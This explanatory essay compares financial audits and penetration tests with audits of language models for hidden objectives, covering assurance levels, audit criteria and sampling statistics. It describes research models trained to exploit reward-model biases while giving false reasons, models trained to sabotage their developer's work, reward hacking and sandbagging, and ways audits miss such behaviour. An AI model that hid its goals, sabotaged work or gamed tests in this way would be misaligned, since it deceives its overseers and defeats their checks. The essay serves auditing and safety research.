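# What a clean result means in financial audits, penetration tests and AI audits for hidden objectives

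## Three kinds of audit and the problem of finding nothing

In an audit, an independent person examines someone else's claim so that other people can rely on it. Accountants have audited company accounts for more than a century. For decades, security firms have sold penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a client's computer systems. More recently, researchers have begun to audit large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, for hidden objectives. A hidden objective is a goal that a model acts on but does not disclose, and that its developer did not intend.

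Any of these examinations can end in a clean result, meaning that the examiner found none of what they were looking for. The result looks the same on paper whether nothing was there or the examiner missed it. Accountants and penetration testers have settled ways of wording a conclusion under that uncertainty. Auditors of AI models do not yet, although they recognize the problem. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the AI developer Anthropic asked, "Did our audit catch everything?"

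### What the auditors examine

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines the financial statements of a company or public body. Management prepares the statements, runs the internal controls that should keep serious errors out of them, and gives the auditor access to the necessary records and people. INTOSAI's *ISSAI 200* (2020), a set of principles for state auditors, requires the auditor to make sure that management accepts these duties before the work begins. The auditor then looks for material misstatements, which are errors large enough to change a decision based on the accounts. Suppose a wholesaler reports that customers owe it £2 million on 4,000 invoices. The auditor picks 60 invoices, matches each to a signed delivery note, writes to the customers to confirm the debts, and finds no discrepancy. The auditor has not checked the other 3,940 invoices, and some of the 60 delivery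 notes could be forged.

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines a penetration test as one in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's defences. The testers agree the rules with the client, map the system, compare what they find with databases of known weaknesses, and try to exploit any matches, since only a successful attack confirms that a weakness is real. A team might, for example, have two weeks to break into an online shop. One tester types a database command into the search box to see whether the server will execute it, another tries guessable staff passwords, and neither gets in. That clean result covers only the attacks the team tried in those two weeks, whereas real attackers, as the guide points out, can take as long as they like.

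A hidden-objective audit investigates whether a model has a hidden objective. Anthropic's researchers use the broader term "alignment audit", which also covers faults such as a habit of flattering the user. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model that they built to practise auditing. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judges in scoring their answers. The researchers taught a version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that reward models have 52 odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They trained it to exploit most of these biases and never admit the reason. The model added chocolate to a sushi recipe, and when an auditor asked why, it replied vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. Its hidden objective was to get a high score from the reward model. A goal like this, which researchers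 deliberately train into a model to test an audit, is a planted objective.

Auditors have several ways to look for an objective like this, and the simplest is to question the model. They chat with it, note odd answers and ask it about itself. They can also write the opening words of its reply and let it continue, which is called prefilling. When Anthropic's auditors began the reply with a line from an imaginary private notepad about what not to mention, the continuation sometimes referred to reward models. Questioning depends on creating a situation that triggers the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models with planted behaviours of 14 types. Models with one of these behaviours give only praise to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally, so an auditor who never poses as an Anthropic researcher will see nothing unusual.

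Automated red-teaming uses other AI models to ask the questions, so it can cover many more situations. In the open-source tool Petri, one model (the auditor) invents a scenario and plays the user and the surrounding software, the model being tested (the target) responds, and a third model (the judge) scores the transcript. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) generated about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions in a trial of Anthropic's pre-release audit, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*.

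The remaining methods need access to more than the model's answers. As a model processes text, its network produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a tool called a sparse autoencoder splits these into features that people can label. While Anthropic's practice model wrote chocolate into a recipe, features for both cooking and reward-model bias were active. The researchers switched the bias features off and on and established that these features caused the model to add the chocolate. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports similar experiments with planted objectives, one of which was to promote an invented dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. Suppressing the features that responded to the planted objectives reduced expression of those objectives to zero.

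Auditors can also search the model's training documents if they have them, but outsiders usually do not. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most third-party assessments of AI still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. In Anthropic's practice case, a search for text about AI models with worrying behaviours led to the documents about reward-model biases. A search using the text of a chocolate omelette recipe would have returned more recipes and nothing suspicious.

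### Two ways to get a clean result

The omelette search would have found nothing even though the explanation was in the same collection of documents. An audit can also miss something for reasons other than a poor choice of query. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, which in their experiment meant unintended workarounds on coding tasks that had no honest solution. With one pair of auditor and target models, the average score was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 10. When the researchers gave the auditor model a real codebase to draw on for its scenarios, the score fell to 1.3. Although the target was the same, someone who had run only the second version could easily have reported that it does not cheat.

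Auditors can also collect evidence without noticing it. Treutlein and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly. The agent's own scores and summary report exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent had collected incriminating transcripts of the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid them. The human found these transcripts by reading the highest-scoring ones individually.

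A hypothetical example with ten models illustrates how to count such errors. Five have a hidden objective and five do not, and an auditor examines all ten without knowing which is which.

| | Hidden objective | No hidden objective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor flags the model | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Clean result | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The detection rate is the share of models with a hidden objective that the audit identifies, here three out of five, or 60%. The miss rate is the remaining 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of models without a hidden objective that the audit wrongly flags, here one in five. Each rate is calculated within one column of the table and describes the quality of the audit.

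Someone who has just received a clean result wants to know the residual risk, which is the chance that the result is wrong. Six models got a clean result and two of them have a hidden objective, so the residual risk is one in three. The miss rate counts the same two models but divides by the number of models with a hidden objective instead of the number of clean results. A 40% miss rate therefore doesn't mean that a cleared model has a 40% chance of having a hidden objective.

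Residual risk also depends on the prior, which is the probability of a hidden objective before the audit. In the table, the prior is one half. Suppose the same auditor instead examines a hundred models, of which only five have a hidden objective. The auditor again catches three of the five and misses two. Of the other 95, the auditor wrongly flags 19 and clears 76. Two of the 78 clean results are wrong, so the residual risk drops from one in three to less than 3%, even though the auditor is no better at detecting hidden objectives.

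Accountants reason with similar quantities under other names. Under ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021), Singapore's version of an international standard, audit risk depends on the risks of material misstatement and on detection risk. The risks of material misstatement roughly correspond to the prior. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor fails to detect a misstatement, so it corresponds to the miss rate.

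An auditor with a single real model sees the audit's result but not whether the model has a hidden objective. Interpreting the result requires rates from other sources. Experiments with planted objectives can supply a detection rate. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of its runs, and in 58.0% with the most helpful additional tool. Its instructions told it that there was something to find, an advantage that a real auditor lacks. The prior probability of a hidden objective is harder to estimate, because these experiments measure how often an auditor catches a planted objective, not how often ordinary training produces one.

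### Three ways to state what remains

An auditor who has found nothing can express the residual risk as a number, such as "the probability that this model has a hidden objective is 3%," or in words, such as "the risk is very low." They can also report only what they did and found, without making a claim about the residual risk, as in "two people spent ten days on the procedures below and found no hidden objective."

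A numerical estimate of the remaining risk is the most useful of these to a reader who has to weigh that risk against a cost. It is also the easiest to prove wrong, and it needs a detection rate and a prior that the auditor can defend. A level in words, such as "very low", needs less support, but two readers may take it to mean quite different things. The bare record makes no claim about remaining risk that could turn out false, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the reader, who is often less able to make it than the auditor.

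Financial auditors tend to express their confidence in words rather than numbers. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the statements as a whole are free from material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. Assurance is the justified confidence that an independent examiner gives to people who rely on a claim, and the standard describes reasonable assurance simply as a high level of it. The evidence has to reduce audit risk to what IDI's *Tool 12.b Monitoring Tool FA* (2025), a checklist for public-sector auditors, calls "an acceptably low level", with no figure attached. Lighter engagements provide weaker grades of assurance. Calculations about samples often support the auditor's opinion, but the opinion itself states the level of assurance in words.

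Penetration testers tend to report a record of what they tested. Scarfone and colleagues warn that testing does not comprehensively evaluate an organisation's security and that limited time often narrows its scope, so a tester who finds no way in has good reason to report the scope and draw no wider conclusion. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has compared penetration testing to a doctor's health check, in *CHECK penetration testing*, and to a financial audit, in a passage reproduced in Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*. In the audit comparison, the organisation's own staff should look for weaknesses day to day, and the outside test checks that their process is good enough. This comparison helps show that a clean test is evidence about the organisation's routine as much as its firewall. It can mislead about the form of the report, because an accountant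 signs an opinion on the whole and a tester normally does not.

Hidden-objective audits have no settled convention for stating their conclusions, though AI developers have so far tended to use words rather than numbers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged there to be a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, also expressed in words, for audits of whole companies. The human auditor in the sabotage trial did give numbers, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the harmless models. A figure above 97% would be enough to block a release, but "below 50%" is a weak clean verdict, since it could mean 2% or 45%.

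### From a clean result to a conclusion

At the end of a hidden-objective audit that found nothing, somebody has to write down what that is worth, and a board, a regulator or a customer then has to decide how far to rely on it. The writer and the reader face the same questions, and the answers build on one another. In order, the work is to:

1. Choose what the audit will claim and how strongly, before the testing starts.
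2. Calculate what a sample with no errors proves, and check which claims about a model a sample can support at all.
3. Record scope and effort as penetration testers do, so that a reader can see what nobody tried.
4. Measure how often the audit misses, by running it on models with planted objectives.
5. Allow for concealment. Auditors who look for fraud expect people to hide things from them, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently while it lasts.
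6. Turn the clean result into a residual probability, or explain why the evidence will not support one.
7. Write the conclusion and say how long it holds, because developers go on changing their models after the auditors have left.

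## Choosing what the audit will claim and how strongly

Before accountants examine any evidence, they agree with the client in an engagement letter what they will examine and what kind of conclusion they will give. They have to choose the kind of conclusion first because it determines how much work they must do. Someone planning a hidden-objective audit faces the same decision and can start from the options accountants use.

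The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international rules for these options. ISA 200 sets the aims of a full audit of accounts, and ISRE 2400 covers a lighter examination called a review. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) applies to assurance about almost anything else, such as a company's report on its water use, so it is the closest fit for an AI model. *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* covers agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant reports findings without giving any assurance.

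### What each engagement involves

Suppose the wholesaler in the earlier example wants outside assurance about the £2 million that customers owe it. For reasonable assurance, the accountant works out how the figure could be wrong. Sales staff might, for instance, record invoices for goods that never left the warehouse. ISAE 3000 also requires the accountant to learn how the company's controls over the figure work and to check that they are in place, which takes more than asking staff. An accountant who expects those controls to prevent errors must test whether they do. If new evidence contradicts the risk assessment, the accountant must revise the assessment and change the plan. The report then gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the figure is fairly stated in all material respects".

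Neither ISAE 3000's definition nor ISA 200's requirement attaches a percentage to "reasonable" assurance. ISA 200 adds only that the level is not absolute, because every audit has inherent limitations. The IAASB asks accountants to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to a level that is acceptably low "in the circumstances of the engagement", so the acceptable risk can differ between clients. A single figure would be hard to defend anyway, because much of the risk depends on the managers' honesty and the quality of their controls, which no sample size can settle.

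For limited assurance, the accountant concentrates on the areas where a material error is likely to arise. With the wholesaler, that might mean comparing the £2 million with last year's figure and asking the sales manager to explain any jump. The accountant doesn't have to test the controls. But if something looks wrong, the accountant must keep investigating until it is clear whether the error is likely to be material. The accountant then reports that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. Because the conclusion is worded negatively, accountants also call this negative assurance.

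Limited assurance carries a higher risk of a wrong conclusion than reasonable assurance. IAASB requires only that it raise readers' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". Limited assurance can therefore mean anything from slightly more than no assurance to slightly less than a full audit provides, and two reports with identical wording can rest on very different amounts of work.

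In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant and the client agree on a list of procedures, and the client confirms that they suit its purpose. The accountant carries them out and reports the findings. IFAC's *Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* (2020) states that the accountant obtains no assurance and expresses no conclusion. XRB's *ISRS (NZ) 4400*, the New Zealand version of the international standard, leaves readers to draw their own conclusions from the findings.

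AUASB's *ASRS 4400*, an Australian standard, explains that the accountant has not assessed materiality or risk and so cannot tell whether the evidence is enough to support a conclusion. PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, a US standard, bars the accountant from giving either an opinion or negative assurance. It also makes the people who asked for the procedures responsible for whether those procedures are sufficient, since they understand their own needs best.

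| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Agreed-upon procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Assess the risks, understand the controls, test any controls relied on | Target the areas where material errors are likely, and follow up anything suspicious | Carry out the agreed list |
| Who judges whether the work is enough | The accountant | The accountant | The client and other named users |
| Form of conclusion | Positive opinion | Whether anything has come to the accountant's attention | None |
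| Clean result for the wholesaler | "In our opinion, the figure is fairly stated" | "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the figure is wrong" | "We matched 60 invoices to delivery notes and found no exceptions" |

### How readers interpret the wording

Readers often expect more from an audit than the auditor has promised, and accountants call the difference the expectation gap. ACCA, an international accountancy body, reports little evidence that the gap has narrowed since people began using the term. One cause it identifies is that public expectations can rise as auditors become able to do more, so better audits do not necessarily close the gap.

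Limited assurance seems especially easy to misread. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) showed the same company disclosure about water management to experienced auditors and to MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. Participants learned that the disclosure had received either reasonable or limited assurance, then rated their confidence in the information. The students trusted limited assurance less than reasonable assurance, but still more than the auditors did. With reasonable assurance, the gap between students and auditors disappeared.

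The experiment used the auditors' confidence as its benchmark, so it shows that the groups disagreed, not which was closer to the true rate of error. It also involved students and a voluntary disclosure, so the result may not hold for regulators or boards. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that "nothing has come to our attention" is the cautious option. The phrase commits the auditor to little, but a reader may take more comfort from it than the auditor intended.

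Surveys of trust do not establish how people understand "reasonable". *What the 2025 Institutional Investor Survey Says About Trust* (2026), from the CAQ, a US audit-industry body, reports that 91% of investors trusted the accuracy of audited financial statements. An investor in that 91% could think that one audited statement in ten contains a material error, or one in a thousand.

### Criteria and materiality

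To judge whether a figure is right, an accountant needs benchmarks, which standard-setters call criteria. For company accounts, the criteria are accounting rules, which specify, for instance, when a sale counts as income. Before accepting work under ISAE 3000, the accountant must establish that the criteria are suitable and will be available to readers, and that the necessary evidence can probably be obtained. If any of these conditions is not met and the client cannot fix the problem, the accountant must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

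The accountant also has to set materiality, the threshold above which an error counts as material. For the wholesaler's £2 million, a £500 mistake is probably immaterial, but a £200,000 one is material. The IAASB requires accountants to consider materiality when they plan the work and when they evaluate the results.

Accountants can measure materiality in money, but hidden objectives have no common unit. A model that quietly promotes an invented dessert brand seems less serious than one that sabotages its developer's code. Frequency is a poor guide to seriousness, because a few hundred unwanted mentions of a dessert may harm nobody, while a single deleted backup could be a disaster. ISAE 3000 allows for qualitative misstatements, so an auditor can define materiality by consequence and, for instance, treat any behaviour that could expose customer data as material even if it happens once.

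A behaviour that is harmless in one setting can be material in another. One model in AuditBench praises only Anthropic's researchers. This would be harmless in a customer-service chatbot but material in an audit of Anthropic's own models, because the people checking the model would get friendlier answers than everyone else.

### Testing "this model has no hidden objective"

Most people who commission a hidden-objective audit want the auditor to conclude that the model has no hidden objective. Whether an auditor can give assurance on that claim depends on whether it provides suitable criteria. The IAASB lists five characteristics of suitable criteria, and Ciferi's *ISAE 3000 Assurance Engagements Guide*, an unofficial summary, explains each in a line. The claim falls short on most of them.

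- Relevance means that the criteria lead to conclusions that help readers decide something. The claim passes, since a board deciding whether to release a model would certainly want to know this.

- Completeness means that the criteria omit no relevant factor. Nobody can list every goal that a model might have. AuditBench contains 14 types of planted behaviour, and a real model could have a fifteenth. The claim also leaves out the settings in which the model runs. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the same model can behave differently after a change to its instructions, filters or tools.

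- Reliability means that different auditors would evaluate the same thing in a reasonably consistent way. This is the most serious failure. Slater and colleagues got very different reward-hacking scores for the same model once their scenarios drew on a real codebase. Auditors also have no agreed test for when a pattern of behaviour amounts to a goal. A model that praises every user might be pursuing approval, or it might have picked up a habit of politeness from its training text.

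- Neutrality means that the criteria do not favour one result. A hidden objective is by definition one that the developer did not intend, and the developer has an interest in how people describe its intentions. If an auditor discovers that a model steers users towards the developer's own products, the developer could reply that it always meant the model to do so. A written statement of intended behaviour, dated before the audit, would largely remove this problem.

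- Understandability means that readers will not interpret the criteria in significantly different ways. "Objective" suggests a deliberate plan to some readers and a statistical tendency to others. "No hidden objective" also sounds like proof, which no sample of conversations can provide.

The evidence is also an obstacle. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the AI investigator missed the planted behaviour in about four runs out of ten, even with its most helpful tool. An auditor with that miss rate cannot reasonably expect to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For both reasons, an accountant following ISAE 3000 would have to decline a request for reasonable assurance on this claim, or negotiate a different claim.

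### Rewriting the claim

A better claim names the behaviours, the settings and the procedures. Here is an example for an invented coding assistant:

> When working on private company code with the instructions and tools of Acme's public coding assistant, Acme Coder 3.2 does not (a) add a security weakness that the user did not ask for; (b) weaken a test so that its own code passes, without telling the user; or (c) give a false reason for a change when the user asks about it. Annex A defines each behaviour with examples. We looked for these behaviours by running 300 automated scenarios, listed in Annex B, and reading the 100 transcripts that the judge model scored highest.

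Auditors can work with this claim because two reviewers can label the same transcripts separately and compare their answers to check reliability directly. The annexes show readers what counts as a failure. Naming the product's actual instructions and tools stops the auditor from testing one configuration while customers use another. Acme and the auditor have applied materiality by leaving out the behaviours they consider harmless.

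The improvement makes the claim less relevant. The board wanted to know whether the model has any hidden objective, and the new claim covers only three behaviours in one setting. Anthropic's practice model might satisfy a claim like this one while still adding chocolate to recipes to score higher with reward models, a behaviour an auditor would not have thought to name in advance.

Including behaviours that cut across topics can cover some of what a narrow claim leaves out. If clause (c) covered false reasons for any choice, not only for changes to code, it would include the practice model's vague answer about depth of flavour. It would also be much harder to grade, because a reviewer has to know the real reason to call the stated one false. Auditors with access to the model's activations or training data are better able to find the real reason than auditors who can only chat with it. The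 report should still tell readers what the audit didn't cover, which takes one sentence: "We did not look for other behaviours, and this report gives no assurance that the model has none."

### New York's bias audits as a precedent

Auditors have already written criteria for one kind of AI audit. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit. The audit must at least analyze disparate impact by comparing how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit" and uses the New York law to illustrate it. All its authors work for BABL AI, which has performed such audits since 2022, so they write from experience but also have a commercial interest in the method.

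In a criterion audit, an independent auditor decides whether a system meets a public list of requirements drawn from a law or another standard. Lam and colleagues derived 14 requirements from the New York law. Eight concern the statistics, such as defining what counts as a positive outcome for a candidate. Three require the company to have someone accountable for bias, and three require it to have carried out a proper risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the statistics. Lam and colleagues added the other six requirements because they doubted that the numbers would be reliable if the company had not thought about where bias could come from.

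The auditor first learns how the system works. The company then submits documents for each requirement, and the auditor checks that they are genuine, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes an overall outcome and whether the system met each requirement. The report should also state the level of assurance.

One proposal is that auditors should preferably check the company's own tests rather than run new ones, partly for efficiency and partly because auditors may not judge their own testing impartially. This is less attractive when looking for hidden objectives, because an auditor could confirm that the developer ran every test in its plan even if those tests had little chance of finding one. The auditor should therefore run at least some of the tests, and a second person can review that work to address the concern about impartiality.

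A hidden-objective audit also lacks two things that made the New York criteria possible: numbers that anyone with the data can recalculate, such as selection rates, and a law that lists what to calculate. The nearest substitute is the developer's published statement of how its models should behave. An auditor who uses it should check that it is specific enough that a model could fail to meet it. Lam and colleagues similarly warn that broad legal requirements lead to weak audits and that very restrictive ones turn the audit into a checklist.

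An employer complies with the New York law if it has had the tool audited within the past year and published a summary of the results, whatever they are. Lam and colleagues found only one regulation that specifies the possible outcomes of an AI audit, the European rules for auditing large online platforms, which provide for positive, positive with comments, and negative. Laws can also set the level of assurance. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a California law that would require limited assurance for companies' greenhouse-gas emissions in 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030.

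Where the law does not set a level of assurance, the auditor and the client have to choose one. The client can then look for an auditor whose criteria are easy to meet, which accountants call opinion shopping. Publishing the criteria and the level of assurance at least lets outsiders notice this.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade audits of AI companies mainly by how much access the auditors have and how much they must rely on the company's word. The costs below are loose estimates that Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain, and the readiness dates are what they expected in January 2026.

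| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Chat-style access to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, and a few internal documents | Partial access to the system's internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Full access to all models, training data, and any person or process | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice and several independent teams |
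| Cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness | Available now | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards | Careless practice, selective reporting of test results | Most concealment by the company, large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs |
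| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled prompting, any intentional concealment | Problems in areas not sampled, long-running concealment | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They acknowledge that some professions would not count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit.

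The lower two levels map loosely onto the accountants' terms. AAL-1 resembles limited assurance in name and in effort, and its sample conclusion is narrow. The auditors state what kind of access they had and report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The sample conclusion for AAL-2 is about the company's conduct. The auditors repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure.

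The scale mostly measures protection against a dishonest company, which is its most important limit for hidden objectives. A developer could be completely open with its auditors and still have unknowingly trained a model with a hidden objective. AAL-2 does include a search for models that deliberately underperform in tests, using access to their internals, but even at AAL-3 the listed remaining uncertainties include unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. A high AAL is therefore good evidence that the auditors tested the right model and saw all the relevant records, but weaker evidence that the model has no hidden objective, because the strength of that evidence also depends on whether the tests can find one.

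### Choosing for a hidden-objective audit today

A workable rule is to report agreed-upon procedures by default and to give limited assurance only on a narrow claim that meets two conditions. The behaviours it covers must be specific enough for independent reviewers to label the same transcripts alike, and the auditor must have shown that the audit can catch those behaviours when researchers plant them in a similar model. The report must state the detection rate. Reasonable assurance is reserved for claims about what the developer did, not the model's objectives.

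Agreed-upon procedures keep the auditor from claiming too much. They suit technical readers, such as a developer's safety team or a regulator with its own specialists, who can judge how much the list is worth. An auditor can also use this form without knowing the detection rate, which most auditors will not know when they investigate a new kind of objective.

A report on agreed procedures suits other readers less well. Under AUASB's standard, accountants may accept such work only if the report's users do not need assurance, and a hospital choosing a chatbot probably does need it. The client also helps to choose the procedures, so a developer could favour tests that it expects its model to pass. A fixed list of procedures is also a poor match for investigative work, such as the close reading of transcripts that exposed the saboteurs in the trial by Treutlein and colleagues. The list can include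 an entry such as "two people spent ten days following any lead they chose", but an accountant would say that this leaves too much discretion to count as an agreed procedure. An AI auditor who includes such an entry should describe the report as a record of work and not claim that it follows the accounting standard.

With limited assurance, the auditor, who understands the tests, takes responsibility for whether they were enough. The auditor must also pursue anything suspicious, a duty that a client-approved list of tests does not create. But readers tend to overestimate how much assurance they are getting, and the standard's minimum is low enough that a weak audit can be reported in the same words as a strong one. Stating the detection rate partly remedies both problems. With a detection rate of 60% on the named behaviours, a clean result would give readers some extra confidence, though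 auditors could disagree about whether it is clearly more than inconsequential. At 20%, a claim of limited assurance would be hard to defend.

The public would most like to have reasonable assurance, the level at which Bhaskar and colleagues found no expectation gap. To give it for a claim about a model's objectives, the auditor would need a very low miss rate and would probably also have to test whether the developer's own safeguards prevent hidden objectives from arising in training. The available evidence falls far short of that standard.

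Claims about the developer's conduct are different because an auditor with enough access can check from logs and records whether the developer ran the tests it described on the model it released. ISAE 3000 allows an assurance engagement to form part of a larger piece of work, so one report could give reasonable assurance about conduct and list the procedures used to look for hidden objectives. The two parts need separate headings and conclusions, or readers may assume that the stronger assurance covers both.

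Either kind of assurance also requires expertise that few accountants have. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant who relies on an outside expert must evaluate that person's competence and objectivity, which would mean asking whether an interpretability researcher has financial ties to the developer. IAASB (2026) has amended the rules on using experts in both ISRE 2400 and ISAE 3000, and the changes apply to new assurance engagements from 15 December 2026.

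The auditor should state in the engagement letter what the audit will claim and how strongly, along with the named behaviours and the access the developer will provide. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor may not accept the work as assurance if the developer refuses access needed to reach any conclusion. The terms can change later only for a good reason, and the auditor must not disregard evidence gathered before the change. So a developer who sees an alarming transcript in the second week cannot turn the audit into a list of procedures that omits it.

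## Calculating what a sample with no errors proves

The example claim about Acme Coder rests on 300 automated scenarios. If the auditor finds none of the three named behaviours in any of them, they can calculate, with 95% confidence, that the behaviours occur in no more than 1.0% of such scenarios. Accountants use the same calculation on invoices, but they attach conditions to it, and a hidden-objective audit meets only some of them.

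### Drawing the sample

Audit sampling means testing some of the items in a group to draw a conclusion about all of them. The international rules are in ISA 530, and XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011) is the New Zealand version. *AS 2315*, from the US audit regulator PCAOB, covers the same topic for American audits.

The accountant begins by defining the population, the sampling unit and what counts as an error. Suppose the wholesaler requires staff to issue an invoice only after the customer has signed a delivery note, and the accountant wants to know whether they follow this rule. The population is the year's 4,000 invoices, the sampling unit is one invoice, and an error is an invoice without a signed note.

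The accountant also needs evidence that the list of invoices is complete, because a sample can only reveal errors in the list it comes from. PCAOB gives the example of a company that ships goods and never records the sale. Testing recorded invoices can't uncover that omission, so the accountant has to sample shipping documents instead. The accountant has to define errors carefully too. When accountants write to customers to confirm debts, some replies disagree with the ledger only because a payment was on its way that day, and XRB does not treat those as misstatements.

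The accountant next chooses the tolerable rate, the highest error rate they will accept. PCAOB suggests 5% or less if they plan to rely heavily on a control and won't test it in any other way, and 10% or more if they expect some assurance from other sources. They must also decide what risk of relying on an unreliable control they will accept. PCAOB mentions 5% to 10%, which corresponds to 90% to 95% confidence.

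Those figures would be alarming for sabotage. Accountants can accept them because a missing signature often doesn't mean the invoice is wrong, and because the sample is only one piece of evidence among several. The PCAOB warns that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing, since an audit combines many related tests. For the same reason, the accountants' 5% and 95% may not suit an AI auditor who lacks those other tests.

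The accountant then draws the sample, for instance by letting a random number generator pick 60 invoice numbers. Every invoice must have a chance of selection, and the accountant must know that chance to do the calculation below. If the company has lost the delivery note for one of the 60 invoices and the accountant has no other way to check that invoice, XRB requires the accountant to count the invoice as an error. If the company had properly cancelled the invoice, the accountant may pick a replacement.

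In AI audits, a transcript that the logging system lost resembles the missing delivery note, and a scenario that ended before the model had a chance to misbehave resembles the cancelled invoice. Counting either as a clean result would exaggerate the evidence.

The accountant compares the errors found in the sample with the tolerable rate. In PCAOB's example, the tolerable rate is 5%, and finding no errors in 60 items is good enough, but finding two or more may not be. The accountant must also look at why an error happened. XRB allows an accountant to treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after doing extra work to confirm it. This rule would also be useful in AI audits, where an auditor may be tempted to explain away a single bad transcript.

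### Two kinds of risk, and samples without a number

Sampling risk is the risk that the accountant reaches a wrong conclusion because they examined only part of the population. The 60 invoices might, by chance, all come from the well-run part of the warehouse. A larger sample reduces this risk.

Non-sampling risk is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as an unsuitable test or an error that the accountant looks at and doesn't recognise. A forged signature can fool the accountant even if they examine all 4,000 invoices. PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can make non-sampling risk negligible, in the version of AS 2315 that applies until 15 December 2026. An AI auditor cannot assume this, because nobody has as much practice at recognising a model's hidden objective as accountants have at recognising a missing delivery note. The formula in the next part covers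 sampling risk only.

Both standards also allow accountants to choose items by judgement. Under XRB's definition, a sample of any size is statistical only if the accountant selects it at random and uses probability theory to evaluate it. PCAOB accepts either approach as sufficient evidence if the accountant applies it properly, and expects a non-statistical sample to be about as large as a well-designed statistical one, or larger. But only a statistical sample lets the accountant measure sampling risk. An accountant who picked 60 invoices by judgement may conclude that the control works, but has no basis for claiming 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

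Much of the work in hidden-objective audits is non-statistical in this sense. A person who follows up odd answers, or reads the transcripts that a judge model scored highest, chooses what to examine by judgement, as the human auditor in the sabotage trial did. The auditor can still report that work, but without an upper limit.

### Deriving the upper limit

Let *p* be the share of invoices with an error. A randomly chosen invoice is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This assumes the draws are independent, which is approximately true when the sample is a small part of the population.

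The accountant has seen *n* correct invoices and wants the highest *p* that is still compatible with that result. At a confidence of *C*, "compatible" means that a clean sample would have had a probability of at least 1 − *C*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *p* gives the upper limit:

> upper limit = 1 − (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*)

If a sample of 59 invoices contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or 4.95%. With 58 invoices it is 5.03%, so 59 is the smallest clean sample that puts the limit below 5%. The PCAOB's 60 items give a limit of 4.87%.

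Taking logarithms turns the equation into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 is for 95% confidence; it becomes 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. The table uses the exact formula to give the number of items that must all be clean.

| To keep the error rate below | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
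|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

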